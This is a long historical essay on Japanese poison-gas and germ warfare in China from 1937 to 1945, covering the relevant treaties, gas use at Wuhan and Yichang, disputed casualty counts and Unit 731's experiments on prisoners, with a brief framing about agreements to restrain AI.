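# Japanese chemical and biological warfare in China, 1937–1945, and what it implies for agreements to restrain AI

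## What rules on gas and germ weapons bound Japan and China?

Between 1937 and 1945 the Japanese army used poison gas in China many hundreds of times. Its germ warfare units, the best known being Unit 731 near the Manchurian city of Harbin, spread plague and other diseases there. Japan almost entirely refrained from using either kind of weapon against the United States, which it fought from December 1941. After the war the American government shielded the scientists of Unit 731 from prosecution in return for their data. Because Japan kept a rule with one enemy while breaking it with another, these war crimes are relevant to any agreement in which strong and weak states make the same promise, including proposed international agreements to restrain AI.

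On 18 September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison in Manchuria in north-eastern China, used an incident on a railway near Mukden as a pretext to overrun the region. Allied prosecutors at the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE, or Tokyo tribunal), which tried Japanese leaders from 1946 to 1948, traced the plot back to 1928 in *Annex 6 Appendix A*. Full-scale war followed in July 1937, after a clash near Beijing. By the end of that year Japanese troops held Beijing, Shanghai and the capital, Nanjing, and the Chinese government fought on from the interior. Japan attacked the United States and Britain in December 1941 and surrendered in August 1945. American entry into the war matters for the law because some of the rules on gas depended on which other countries were in the war.

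### The Hague rules

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments drew up a declaration whose parties promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces the text in *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* shows that Japan ratified in October 1900, China ratified in November 1904, and Britain joined in 1907. The United States never joined.

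The wording is narrow. Gas that troops release from canisters on the ground does not come from a projectile, and a shell that also does serious damage by explosion arguably does not have gas as its "sole object". Germany was a party when its army released chlorine from thousands of canisters at Ypres in April 1915, and a lawyer could defend the attack by pointing out that the army had fired no projectiles.

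The declaration also held only under certain conditions. It bound its parties only in a war between two or more of them, and it lapsed once a non-party joined one of the belligerents. Between July 1937 and December 1941 it's fairly easy to say what this meant: Japan and China were both parties, they were fighting each other, and the declaration applied. (Neither government had declared war, and Tokyo called the fighting an "incident", so a stickler could argue even this.)

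On the plain words of the text, the declaration stopped applying between Japan and China when the United States, which had never had its protection, entered the war. China lost its one specific treaty rule on gas just as it gained its most powerful ally. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid holding a party to the ban while it fought a coalition that included a state outside the declaration, but in this case the clause released Japan from its promise to the country it had attacked.

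In the IMTFE's *Obligations Assumed and Rights Acquired by Japan*, the Tokyo judges considered clauses of this general kind in the 1907 Hague conventions. They held that such a convention stopped being a direct treaty duty when a state outside the convention entered the war, but remained good evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as obligatory. The judges did not apply this reasoning to the gas declaration in that chapter. The same reasoning would seem to apply, but that is an inference, not a ruling.

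The 1907 convention on the laws of war on land has a broader prohibition. Article 23(a) of its regulations forbids belligerents to use "poison or poisoned weapons" and does not mention projectiles. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention respecting the laws and customs of war on land* shows that Japan ratified it in December 1911, with a reservation on an unrelated article, and that China acceded in May 1917. The Tokyo judgment omits China from its list of parties, which looks like a plain mistake. So this ban, too, applied between the two countries as a treaty from 1937 to 1941.

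The 1907 Hague Convention IV had an even stricter participation clause, which made the treaty binding only if every belligerent was a party. Britain and the United States had both ratified it in 1909, so their entry into the war did not stop it from applying. But Italy, which was in the war on Japan's side from December 1941, had signed the treaty and never ratified it. Read literally, the clause then released every belligerent from its duties under the treaty.

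It is harder to say whether "poison" in 1907 included gas. A note in *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, describes the gas declaration as an application of older customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering. On that view, the ban on poison had always covered gas. But the 1899 conference adopted both a poison ban and a gas declaration, which would be odd if the poison ban already covered gas. The American record also counts against the broad reading. The United States did not join the gas declaration, but it ratified the 1899 land-war convention, which banned poison, in 1902, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention with respect to the laws and customs of war on land* records. It later ratified the 1907 version too. American officials evidently did not think that these ratifications meant giving up gas.

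### The Washington treaty of 1922

Both sides used gas on a large scale in the First World War, after which a rule about projectiles looked outdated. Governments next tried to restrict gas at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how a subcommittee on chemical warfare concluded that governments could not practicably restrict research or manufacture, and that the only workable limit was a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American delegation rejected this, and the former Secretary of State Elihu Root drafted a general prohibition, which became Article V of a treaty on submarines and noxious gases.

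Japan signed the treaty, along with the United States, Britain, France and Italy. France then refused to ratify it because of the submarine provisions, and it never entered into force. China was at the conference for other business and was not a signatory. Even if the treaty had entered into force, it would have given China little protection at first, because the five signatories agreed to be bound "between themselves" and merely invited other nations to adhere.

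Only the language survived. Root's text described the use of gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world", and diplomats copied that phrase almost word for word into the next agreement.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

People who say that gas was illegal in the Second World War usually have the Geneva Protocol in mind. It bans the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war, but not their possession. The treaty came out of a conference on the international arms trade, and how it emerged there explains much about its form.

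The United States opened with a proposal to ban exports of poison gas. Zanders recounts that delegates quickly saw this would favor countries with a chemical industry, which could still make gas for themselves, while countries without one could no longer buy it. The Italian delegate, General de Marinis, argued that an export ban without a ban on use would give the producers a disproportionate advantage. Brazil's delegate made the same point about equality, and the conference's military committee warned that a powerful state outside the agreement would threaten even the producers inside it. The delegates eventually dropped the export ban and prohibited use instead. Poland had the germ clause added, and its delegate, General Sosnkowski, had to argue for it again when the drafters left it out.

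This removed the unfairness of the export ban, but it still left countries without a large chemical industry at a disadvantage. A year earlier, a League of Nations committee had warned that a hostile neighbour with such an industry could make gas in secret and use it against an unprepared population. The Protocol still allowed that neighbour to stockpile gas.

Signing was not enough to create obligations. Under the final clauses, which Refworld (1925) reproduces, each power is bound only towards other powers that have also deposited their ratifications. The membership therefore matters a great deal:

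| Rule | Japan | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas declaration, 1899 | Ratified 1900 | Ratified 1904 | Never joined | Joined 1907 |
| Land-war convention with poison ban, 1907 | Ratified 1911 | Joined 1917 | Ratified 1909 | Ratified 1909 |
| Washington treaty, 1922 (never in force) | Signed | Not a signatory | Signed and ratified | Signed |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Signed 1925, ratified 1970 | Joined 1929 | Signed 1925, ratified 1975 | Ratified 1930 |

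China was a party to the Protocol throughout the war, but Japan and the United States were not. The Soviet Union had joined in 1928 and Britain in 1930. The Protocol therefore prohibited both from using gas or germ weapons against China, but it placed no such limit on Japan, which was attacking China. It also did not prohibit China from using gas first against Japan.

Even if Japan had ratified the Protocol, it would have promised little more than not to use gas or germ weapons first. Zanders stresses that the Protocol was a contract between its parties, so a breach by one released its victim. Many governments spelled this out when they joined. In the party list that ProCon reproduces, both Britain and the Soviet Union stated that the Protocol bound them only towards other parties, and would cease to bind them towards an enemy that broke it or whose allies did. A party could therefore make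 gas, store it and train with it, and the reservations openly allowed it to retaliate in kind, with gas of its own, as soon as an enemy used gas. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, accordingly calls the Protocol a no-first-use agreement.

There were no inspectors, and the Protocol set no penalty for a breach and made no provision for punishment by states other than the victim. (What other League members chose to do about Japan is a separate matter from what the Protocol required of them.) The only sanction clearly envisaged in the arrangement was retaliation with the victim's own gas. This may be quite a good sanction between two well-armed powers, but a party with no chemical arsenal received the promise without the means of retaliation that was supposed to make it credible. Later treaties had to close that gap.

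### A treaty, a custom or an expectation

Selective defection means breaking a rule of restraint against parties that cannot retaliate while keeping it towards those that can. The term fits Japan's conduct well if such a rule bound Japan. But Japan had not ratified the agreement most often cited against it, which raises the question of what rule it broke.

The argument that a treaty barred Japan from using gas in China rests on the Hague rules. In *Annex 6 Appendix D* of the IMTFE indictment, the Tokyo prosecutors charged that Japan's use of poison gas against China breached the 1899 declaration, Article 23(a), and Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles. They did not cite the Geneva Protocol in that charge. The two Hague rules make a respectable case for the years before December 1941, at least against gas shells, and against every kind of gas if "poison" in Article 23(a) includes gas. The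 Japanese army, however, argued that its irritants were not poison gas at all. The Versailles article gives limited support because, although it mentions the use of gas as already prohibited, it only obliges Germany not to make or import gas, and China had refused to sign the treaty.

No treaty in force for Japan mentioned germ weapons. The Hague rules against poison could cover them, but only if deliberately spread disease counts as a form of poison. The American advisory committee at the Washington conference had put gas in the same class as "poisoning wells, introducing germs of disease", as though everyone already agreed that those two were forbidden. But this was only an American committee's opinion, and the treaty that followed covered gas but not germs.

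Customary law would fill these gaps if a customary ban existed by 1937. Japan's own conduct is some of the better evidence that one did. It had accepted the Hague rules and signed both the Washington treaty and the Protocol. At Geneva in 1925, the Swiss delegation proposed a text recognising that international law already prohibited chemical warfare. According to Zanders, Japan's delegate preferred that text to the military committee's more cautious one. After taking that position, Japan could not easily maintain in 1937 that no such rule bound it.

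Lawyers at the same conference could not agree that the rule existed. They needed an answer because the draft arms convention allowed export licences only for weapons whose use international law did not prohibit. A three-man subcommittee studied the question for eight days and offered alternatives instead of a single answer. De Marinis said flatly that international law contained no provision against the use of gas. By 1937, after several dozen ratifications, the custom was certainly stronger, though Italy had gassed Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935–36 and the League's members had failed to stop it. The custom was probably real by then, in the sense that no major power would have openly denied it, but a careful lawyer could still have contested its scope. Only later did most governments and scholars come to regard the ban as customary law binding on everyone.

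The last of the three readings, expectation, is the least legal and perhaps the closest to how governments behaved. Each power expects the others to hold back for as long as it does, because each could retaliate with gas. This explains why the parties cared so much about their reservations, and how the United States could belong to the same restraint regime (the treaties, customs, threats and expectations that together keep states from using or building something) without being a party to the Protocol. But if the expectation depends on the ability to retaliate, then a country that could not, such as China, was never fully covered by it, and Japan's use of gas there would hardly count as defection. That is a reason not to rely on expectation alone. Japan had given China actual undertakings at The Hague, and those did not depend on China having gas of its own.

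The Japanese government did distinguish between its enemies in this way in its promises about prisoners and internees. It had signed the 1929 Geneva convention on prisoners of war but, as with the Protocol, had not ratified it. In January 1942 Foreign Minister Togo Shigenori promised to apply the convention, with the necessary changes, to American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand prisoners. The next month the government made a further promise, conditional on reciprocity, that covered enemy civilian internees. The IMTFE prosecutors argued that this second promise was an assurance to all the nations at war with Japan except the Republic of China. Japanese forces went on to mistreat Western prisoners terribly, so the promises are better evidence of which enemies the government thought it owed an assurance than of how its forces behaved.

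## How did the Japanese army use gas in China?

The Japanese army began to study gas during the First World War. Doglia (2018), in *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal*, traces much of the early push to Koizumi Chikahiko, an army surgeon who had worked on asphyxiating gases since 1911 and called for a Japanese gas arsenal as soon as news of Ypres arrived. The army set up a chemical weapons laboratory under his guidance in 1917 and a larger research institute in 1919. Walter Metzner taught Japanese army and navy scientists from 1925 to 1927. He was a student of Fritz Haber, the chemist who had led Germany's gas effort. This work broke no rule that bound Japan, because the Hague texts restricted only what armies did in war.

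Gas production began in 1929 on Okunoshima, a small island in the Inland Sea near Hiroshima. The army moved out the three families who lived there, and by 1937 the island no longer appeared on official maps. Doglia counts more than 6,800 people who worked at the factory over its lifetime, and puts its output from 1931 to 1945 at 6,616 tons. Protective clothing was poor, and gas injured so many workers that the twenty-bed dispensary took in about seventy patients a day. From 1937 a second plant, at Sone on Kyushu, filled shells and bombs with the gas.

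Officers learned to use gas at the Narashino school, which the army opened near Tokyo in 1933. Doglia counts 225 trainees in the first year and 1,371 in 1941. A 1936 military textbook presented gas as a "humane weapon" that did not kill, and Japanese generals repeated the idea ten years later when American investigators questioned them.

The army named its gases by colour, according to a survey of old gas munitions by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Green meant tear gas, red meant the sneezing and vomiting agents, and yellow meant the blister agents, mustard and lewisite. Officers in the field called the irritants "special smoke", a term that mainly referred to the arsenic-based red agents. Mustard, lewisite and phosgene are casualty agents, used to kill or cause lasting injury.

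Japan's gas arsenal was small by the standards of the other powers. Doglia puts Japanese production at about a twentieth of American production. American officers who inspected the programme after the surrender concluded in the *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, GHQ AFPAC, 1946) that Japan could at no point have fought a large gas war against a first-class power. But the arsenal was sufficient for use against Chinese infantry.

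### From irritants to mustard gas

According to Doglia, the army ministry forbade lethal gas in China when full-scale war began in July 1937, because it feared the international repercussions. Troops started using irritants almost at once. Wakabayashi, in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (1994), draws on Japanese army papers that the historians Awaya Kentaro and Yoshimi Yoshiaki found in the 1980s. He describes the first uses as trials to give the army experience for a future war with the Soviet Union. Many field commanders were reluctant to use gas because they thought it demeaning and worried that their troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938, stiff Chinese resistance had overcome this reluctance, and gas became a routine weapon.

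In October 1937 the army also set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to find out how well the Chinese had prepared for gas, and it sent four field sections to China that year with a similar task. This intelligence could serve attack as well as defence. Colonel Yokoyama Takeshige, a former assistant commandant of the Narashino school, rewrote the army's old gas manual from memory for the Americans. In his version, the enemy's masks and training are the most important thing to investigate before a gas attack, because they determine how much effect it will have.

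The army's high command approved the use of irritant gas. Field Marshal Hata Shunroku, who commanded Japanese forces in central China in 1938, told the Americans that Imperial General Headquarters in Tokyo had approved his request to use tear and sneezing gas. His troops used both in the Xuzhou campaign that May, and again in the advance on Wuhan, the cluster of cities on the Yangtze to which much of the Chinese government had withdrawn. Walter Grunden, in a chapter of Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017), quotes Hata giving two accounts of what the approval covered. He first said that headquarters authorised each case separately, and then that troops could use sneezing gas at any time without specific permission. The second account fits the scale of later gas use much better.

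During the Wuhan campaign, between 20 August and 12 November 1938, two Japanese armies carried out over 375 gas attacks, an average of more than four a day. This count comes from the Chinese military historian Ji Xueren, cited in Deng and Evans (1997), *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*. The two armies used some 43,000 canisters of toxic smoke and fired more than 9,000 gas rounds from mortars.

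It is harder to say when the army moved on to casualty agents. On 13 May 1939, in Directive 452, Imperial General Headquarters ordered field units to "employ special material yellow and study its operational value" in occupied territory. Yellow meant mustard or lewisite, so by this date at the latest Tokyo had not only shipped casualty agents to China but also ordered their use.

Doglia dates the regular use of deadly agents from December 1938, five months before the directive. According to an American wartime summary quoted by Grunden, there was no proof of lethal gas use before the autumn of 1939. But in July 1938 a British doctor named Talbot examined nineteen Chinese soldiers after fighting at Matang on the Yangtze. He found ulcerated skin, damaged lungs and several lost eyes, and concluded that mustard gas was the cause. An officer of the US Chemical Warfare Service read his report and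 thought lewisite more likely. He believed the Japanese were running a small field test, "using the Chinese for test animals". Both men thought the soldiers had been exposed to a casualty agent. All this evidence would fit reasonably well with small trials in 1938, followed by a formal order in 1939 to study the results on a larger scale.

Some of the early Chinese evidence is weaker than it looked. In June 1938 Chinese troops took two secret orders from the bodies of Japanese officers near Anqing, and the Chinese government submitted them to the League of Nations. The English translation in Wakabayashi's collection identifies "green gas" as chlorine. In the Japanese colour code green meant tear gas, so this part of the orders probably refers to that. Colonel Joseph Stilwell, then the American military attaché, also doubted the chlorine claim, but he was satisfied that the Japanese had often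 used tear and sneezing gas.

Historians also disagree with the first American investigators about whether the emperor approved the use of gas. The Chief Chemical Officer's report traced the decision to use gas in China to the Chief of the Army General Staff, and judged that he had probably acted without the emperor's prior agreement. Doglia considers the emperor's approval certain. Wakabayashi cites the general view among Japanese historians that directives like number 452 normally went out with the emperor's knowledge and consent. The later historians have the better evidence, because the Americans depended on officers who feared prosecution, and the army had burned most of its records on 15 August 1945. Still, none of these works presents a document showing that the emperor approved a particular order, which would be stronger evidence than an argument from normal procedure.

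### Six hundred candles

One of the few army documents to survive the burning is a top-secret booklet from April 1939, *Lessons from the China Incident* No. 7. The army's education inspectorate compiled it from reports of recent battles, and the Americans translated it in full. Its second example comes from near the start of the Wuhan campaign.

At half past six on the morning of 22 August 1938, a Japanese infantry battalion attacked a hill beside the Yangtze, called Wu-Kwei Hill in the translated account. Its soldiers released gas by lighting 600 candles of "special smoke", timing the attack to coincide with bombing by naval aircraft. The account's entry on protective equipment describes the Chinese as "utterly unprotected". They had been firing fiercely, but soon stopped and began to retreat. The battalion pursued them and had advanced about four kilometres by noon, with only two of its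 men slightly wounded. The Chinese left behind a mortar, a number of machine guns and many gas casualties.

Nobody can say how many men the battalion would have lost without gas, and the bombing presumably helped. The compilers picked examples that would teach officers to use the weapon, but they included failures as well as successes. In one action the commander released the smoke in the wrong weather and it blew away. In another the smoke covered the whole Chinese line, but the infantry lacked the nerve to follow it in. The compilers also warned that Chinese troops would soon return to an abandoned position unless the Japanese broke through while the smoke lasted. Still, the successes are striking. Five candles drove off a force that had almost overrun a battalion headquarters, and three repelled a night attack by about 200 men.

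The compilers recorded the Chinese troops' protection against gas for only five of the successful actions. In four of them the troops had none. In the fifth, most officers from company commander upwards carried masks, but their men apparently did not. The compilers cautioned that the results came from fighting an army with little equipment or training against gas, and that it was too early to predict from them how gas would perform in future wars.

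Chinese defences against gas were poor. Most masks were poor-quality imports, and those made in China were worse. In armies outside the central government's direct control, only officers had them. Many front-line soldiers in the government's own armies had masks, but some carried them without the filter canister attached, and others mistook ordinary smoke for gas and ran. According to Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (1992), Chinese soldiers also improvised masks by wrapping crushed charcoal or pebbles in cloth. China had no gas to retaliate with.

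This helps explain why a Japanese commander would want special smoke. As Grunden notes, Japanese units in China were often outnumbered, and gas helped to make up for that. It let a battalion take a defended hill with almost no losses. Defenders with good masks could have stayed at their guns, and defenders with their own gas could have retaliated.

### Yichang, October 1941

By 1941 the army was also using gas to save positions it was about to lose. That October, Chinese forces attacked Yichang, a river port in Hubei province that the Japanese had ringed with strong points, and broke through. According to Grunden, the garrison responded by firing gas shells for more than four hours, and the Japanese dropped over 300 gas bombs on the Chinese positions. An American chemical warfare officer assigned to General Stilwell investigated and confirmed the use of mustard and tear gas. He also found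 signs of lewisite, and put the casualties at 1,600, of whom 600 died.

The American attaché in Chongqing, the wartime capital, had called the first reports vague and unconfirmed, and the Russians there had also doubted them. Opinion shifted after Jack Belden, an American reporter, visited the front and spoke to doctors and soldiers. A Chinese military spokesman then announced about 1,350 gas casualties and 750 deaths, figures that Wakabayashi reproduces from an American intelligence file. The American officer had found more casualties but fewer deaths. Such a gap is unsurprising for a battlefield count, and by either count gas killed hundreds of men in about three days.

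Awaya and Yoshimi, working from Japanese documents, concluded that only the gas prevented a disastrous defeat. It is less clear who gave permission. Jeanne Guillemin, in another chapter of Friedrich and colleagues, quotes a brief that the American prosecutor Thomas Morrow helped write for the Tokyo tribunal in May 1946. According to the brief, Japanese documents and officers indicated that the army used gas in emergencies with Tokyo's permission through 1942. Yichang was certainly an emergency, but the brief describes a general policy, not an order for that battle.

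Deng and Evans report that on 28 May 1942 Japanese troops used gas to kill over 800 people hiding in tunnels under the village of Beitan, in Hebei province. By then Japan was also at war with the United States and Britain, and the army had ordered its commanders not to use gas against them.

### Was special smoke only police gas?

In April 1946 Lieutenant Colonel John Beebe of the US Chemical Warfare Service questioned several of the men who had run the war in China. When he told Tojo Hideki, war minister from 1940 and prime minister from 1941, that the army had used gas there, Tojo replied that he had absolutely forbidden casualty agents and had allowed only gases that made people cough, sneeze or weep. Tojo said that police forces all over the world, including those in America, used these gases, and then asked about the atom bomb.

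The other officers gave much the same answer. Hata defined poison gas as gas that kills or permanently disables, which left out the irritants. General Kawabe Masakazu, chief of staff in central China during 1938, said he thought the treaties did not cover special smoke. Fukuda Masaki, a Narashino graduate who in 1985 was second in command of the chemical school of Japan's postwar armed forces, later made a similar argument. Wakabayashi quotes him as saying that the red agent was not strictly a toxic gas, and that the army had used it only to incapacitate people for a time, as Western police did.

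This defence has some merit. Police did use tear gas, and the American report classed tear and sneezing gas as "harassing agents". But the generals' case depended on the claim that special smoke did not kill, and their own booklet contradicts that claim.

Beebe showed Kawabe a copy of *Lessons from the China Incident*, which bore Kawabe's name. Its chapter on Chinese defences mentions three kinds of death. Some soldiers suffocated because they had put on masks without opening the canister, and others because they had pushed their faces into the ground to escape the smoke. Among soldiers who came into contact with special smoke, some of the worst affected "bled through their noses and mouths and died from asphyxiation". Beebe also confronted Tojo with reports of such deaths. Tojo blamed the Chinese, saying they had overreacted to harmless agents and did not know how to use their masks. This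 callous explanation might account for the first two kinds of death, but not the third, which the gas itself caused. The army's own education inspectorate had reported deaths from the gas in print seven years before the generals denied them.

The comparison with the police also fails because police use tear gas to disperse a crowd or make an arrest, while Japanese soldiers used special smoke to make people easier to kill. In one case described in the booklet, a sergeant lit a candle about 30 metres from a pillbox, waited until smoke surrounded it, then went round behind it and killed the five men inside while they were still suffering from the gas. According to Deng and Evans, a former soldier, Kaneko Yasuji, recalled that his unit used sneezing gas to drive 130 soldiers and civilians into the open and shot them. A gas that kills few people by itself can still lead to a great many deaths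 when infantry follow it in, and the army trained its men to use it this way.

The law doesn't fit the generals' definition either. The 1899 declaration covered "deleterious" gases as well as asphyxiating ones, and "deleterious" means harmful, not deadly. The generals would have had a stronger argument that the declaration covered only projectiles, which left out candles. But the army also fired special smoke in shells. At one river crossing in the booklet, a mortar battalion fired some 80 of them in under three minutes. The compilers consistently distinguish these shells from ordinary explosive and shrapnel rounds, which suggests that their main or only purpose was to spread gas, a use very close to what Japan had promised to avoid.

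The defence also leaves out mustard and lewisite. Kawabe said that no one had these casualty agents and that their use was forbidden. Directive 452 shows otherwise, and the fighting at Yichang took place while Hata commanded all the Japanese armies in China proper. Grunden concludes, convincingly, that the generals were obviously lying on many such points.

### How many attacks, and how many casualties?

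The Chinese government kept a running count during the war, and by November 1941 it had announced 876 gas attacks. Two later counts have shaped most of what historians write. The first is a Nationalist Chinese count from 1946. The second comes from a history that the Chinese army's anti-chemical research division published in 1991, by the same Ji Xueren whom Deng and Evans cite. (Wakabayashi spells his name Chi Hsueh-jen.)

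| Count | Uses of gas | Casualties | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 count, as Guillemin gives it | 1,312 | 26,968 | 2,086 |
| 1946 count, as Wakabayashi gives it | 1,312 | 36,968 | Not given |
| Ji's history, 1991 | 2,091 | About 80,000 | About 10,000 |

The first two rows must go back to the same source, because the number of uses is identical and the casualty figures differ by a single digit. Somebody presumably miscopied a 2 as a 3, or the reverse. Guillemin takes her figure from the prosecutors' brief of May 1946, the earliest document either historian cites. The brief relied on Major Woo Chia Shing, a Chinese officer who had custody of the records. Wakabayashi took much of his summary from Japanese newspaper reports about Ji's book. This seems to favour the lower number, but Grunden also gives 36,968, and a typist in Tokyo could have made the mistake just as easily as a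 later author. Woo's records would settle the matter, but neither historian reproduces them.

According to the brief, those records came from the war ministry in Tokyo, but Wakabayashi calls the figures Nationalist ones. A Nationalist source is more plausible, at least for the casualties. Japanese staff officers could have counted their own gas attacks, but it is hard to see how they could have known the exact number of Chinese injured.

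Wakabayashi thinks the 1946 count is too low, whichever digit is right, mainly because it came almost entirely from battles against China's regular armies, most of them Nationalist. It left out the campaigns in north China in which the Japanese army tried to destroy Communist guerrillas by burning, killing and looting everything in their areas. Ji found 423 uses of gas in such campaigns in Chinese army telegrams and the statements of Japanese prisoners, with over 33,000 casualties, many of them civilians. That is about 78 casualties per attack, compared with 28 for attacks on regular troops.

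Reports from individual battles also suggest that the 1946 brief's total of 2,086 gas deaths is too low. If gas killed 600 people at Yichang and over 800 at Beitan, those two battles alone would make up two-thirds of that total. Either both reports are badly inflated or the brief missed many deaths.

The higher total is also open to question, because Ji wrote for the Chinese army and his book appeared while Beijing was pressing Tokyo to pay for removing the gas shells that Japanese troops had left behind. Wakabayashi acknowledges that the book is slanted, but he also reports the view of Awaya, a leading Japanese authority on the subject, that it is highly reliable and agrees with Japanese army sources on many points.

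Another reason for caution is that Ji's figure of some 47,000 casualties among regular troops may be partly an estimate. It averages 28.2 casualties for each of 1,668 uses of gas, and the 1946 count gives the same average if its casualty figure was 36,968. The averages would match if Ji had found 356 more attacks and assumed that each caused as many casualties as the old average. The match may be a coincidence, and his figure of about 6,000 deaths among these troops is too high to have come from the 1946 count in the same way. The guerrilla figure could be wrong in a different way, since small attacks on villages were less likely than massacres to leave a record, and leaving them out would raise the average number of casualties per attack.

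The figures don't support some claims about the total. Citing press reports of Ji's work, Wakabayashi wrote in his 1994 article that Communist troops and civilians made up almost 80 per cent of the victims. In the figures from his earlier article, anti-guerrilla operations account for about 41 per cent.

On present evidence, the Japanese army made well over a thousand gas attacks in China, and quite possibly around two thousand. The number of casualties is much less certain. The lowest figure based on documents is under 30,000, but it probably omits most of the guerrilla war. Another serious estimate is 80,000, though nobody has been able to check it in full. Most attacks used irritants. Ji could identify the gas in 671 cases, of which 125, just under a fifth, involved mustard or another lethal agent.

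He also lists 39 episodes outside battle in which the Japanese tested gas on Chinese prisoners, about 3,000 of whom died.

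## What did Japan's germ warfare units do in China?

The doctors who ran Japan's germ warfare programme routinely killed prisoners in tests. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, trace the programme to 1932, when Ishii Shiro, an army surgeon and microbiologist, persuaded his superiors that Japan needed one. Ishii had read the Japanese delegation's report on the Geneva Protocol. He reasoned that governments would not have banned germ weapons unless the weapons had great potential, and that Japan would fall behind without them.

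### A water-purification service

That year the army set up a laboratory for Ishii's work at its medical school in Tokyo. In the autumn of 1933 he began experimenting on people at Beiyinhe, a village about 100 kilometres south of Harbin. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) describes this as a feasibility study, with about ten doctors, all using false names, and a staff of around a hundred. The army wanted to know whether it could conduct such experiments in occupied Manchuria and whether they would produce anything useful. It was evidently satisfied, because it made the unit official in 1936 and by the autumn of 1939 was running a large research complex at Pingfang, outside Harbin.

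Unit 731's official name was the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department of the Kwantung Army. The name was a good cover because it was partly true. Ishii had patented a water filter, and one of the unit's eight divisions worked on water supply and disease prevention. An army fighting in China badly needed clean water, so a unit with that name had an innocent reason to employ bacteriologists and send them wherever the troops went.

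The army set up similar departments in Beijing (Unit 1855), Nanjing (Unit 1644), Guangzhou (Unit 8604) and, after it captured the city in 1942, Singapore (Unit 9420). A separate organisation, Unit 100, worked on diseases of horses and other livestock. Tsuneishi counts 10,045 staff across the network at the end of 1939, nearly half of them in Tokyo and Pingfang. Presumably not all of them worked on germ warfare, since some only purified water. Pingfang eventually had a staff of about 3,000.

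Ishii persistently promoted his own ideas, but Unit 731 answered directly to the commander-in-chief of the Kwantung Army. General Yamada Otozo, the last to hold that post, confirmed this after Soviet troops captured him. The Soviet Union tried Yamada and eleven other Japanese at Khabarovsk in December 1949. Their testimony and the orders that Soviet troops found in Manchuria are still among the main sources on the unit. In one of those orders, from July 1940, Yamada's predecessor arranged rail transport to central China for Unit 731 personnel and top-secret freight.

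Authority for the unit also came from Tokyo. The Kwantung Army's chief of staff proposed it to the war ministry in April 1936, and the emperor approved the plan that year. But the ministry's journal describes only a unit to prevent epidemics among people and another to prevent them among horses. Kawashima Kiyoshi, who had run a division of Unit 731, testified at Khabarovsk that the emperor had given secret instructions for germ warfare. The journal entry shows only that the emperor approved the units under their cover names.

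The army hid the unit's purpose from some of its own recruits too. In August 2026 a museum in Harbin devoted to Unit 731's crimes released 185 pages of service records from the branch at Hailar, near the Soviet and Mongolian borders. According to Global Times' *New archives on notorious Unit 731 reveal Japanese military’s cover-up* (2026), this was one of five branches in north-eastern China, and some of its men had enlisted in what looked like ordinary infantry units, such as Manchuria Unit 97 or Unit 177. They then trained for three months at Unit 731's headquarters before going to Hailar.

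The records cover 156 men, who filled them in for Japan's health ministry when they left the army after the war. According to Xinhua's *New evidence reaffirms Japan's germ warfare crimes in China* (2026), they list names, ranks, enlistment dates, duties, transfers and postwar whereabouts. Soviet forces had captured 145 of the men, and a court in Khabarovsk tried four of them in 1950, after the main trial. The records are good evidence of how the army concealed its recruitment, because they trace each man's postings. They don't help establish the number of victims, because none of the listed details concerns experiments or attacks, and the men had little reason to volunteer such information on a government form.

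### Experiments on prisoners

For years, staff at Pingfang deliberately killed prisoners in experiments. The Japanese military police in Manchuria sent them people it wanted dead, without trial. Most were Chinese, many of them from the resistance, and the rest included Russians. Official papers used the term "special consignments", and the staff called the prisoners "logs". The doctors infected them with plague, cholera, typhoid and many other diseases, froze their limbs, and cut some of them open alive. Kawashima testified that a prisoner who recovered from one disease was used in an experiment with another, and that nobody left the prison alive.

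They also tested weapons on prisoners outdoors, at a proving ground near Anda. Nishi Toshihide, another of the unit's division chiefs, described watching a test there in January 1945. His colleagues tied ten Chinese prisoners to stakes and set off a bomb that carried gas gangrene, and all ten died within a week.

The usual figure of 3,000 deaths comes from Kawashima, who told the Khabarovsk court that at least 600 prisoners died each year and that the unit was at Pingfang for five years, from 1940 to 1945. The figure is a participant's estimate, calculated by multiplying those two numbers. Kawashima offered it as a minimum and said he did not know how many people had died before 1940. It also covers only Pingfang. Tsuneishi writes that every unit in the network experimented on people, most systematically Unit 731 and Unit 1644. *In Japan, newly released archives reveal the scale of human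 experimentation* (Pons, 2025) describes new documents showing that units other than Unit 731 did so too.

Tsuneishi's own figure of 850 deaths is lower but rests on two documents, a list of the pathology specimens that a Unit 731 doctor took to Japan in July 1943 and a report that Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor wrote for the American occupation authorities in December 1947. He assumes that each specimen represents one dead person. Plague accounts for 246 of the specimens, cholera for 135, epidemic haemorrhagic fever for 101 and "suicide" for 30.

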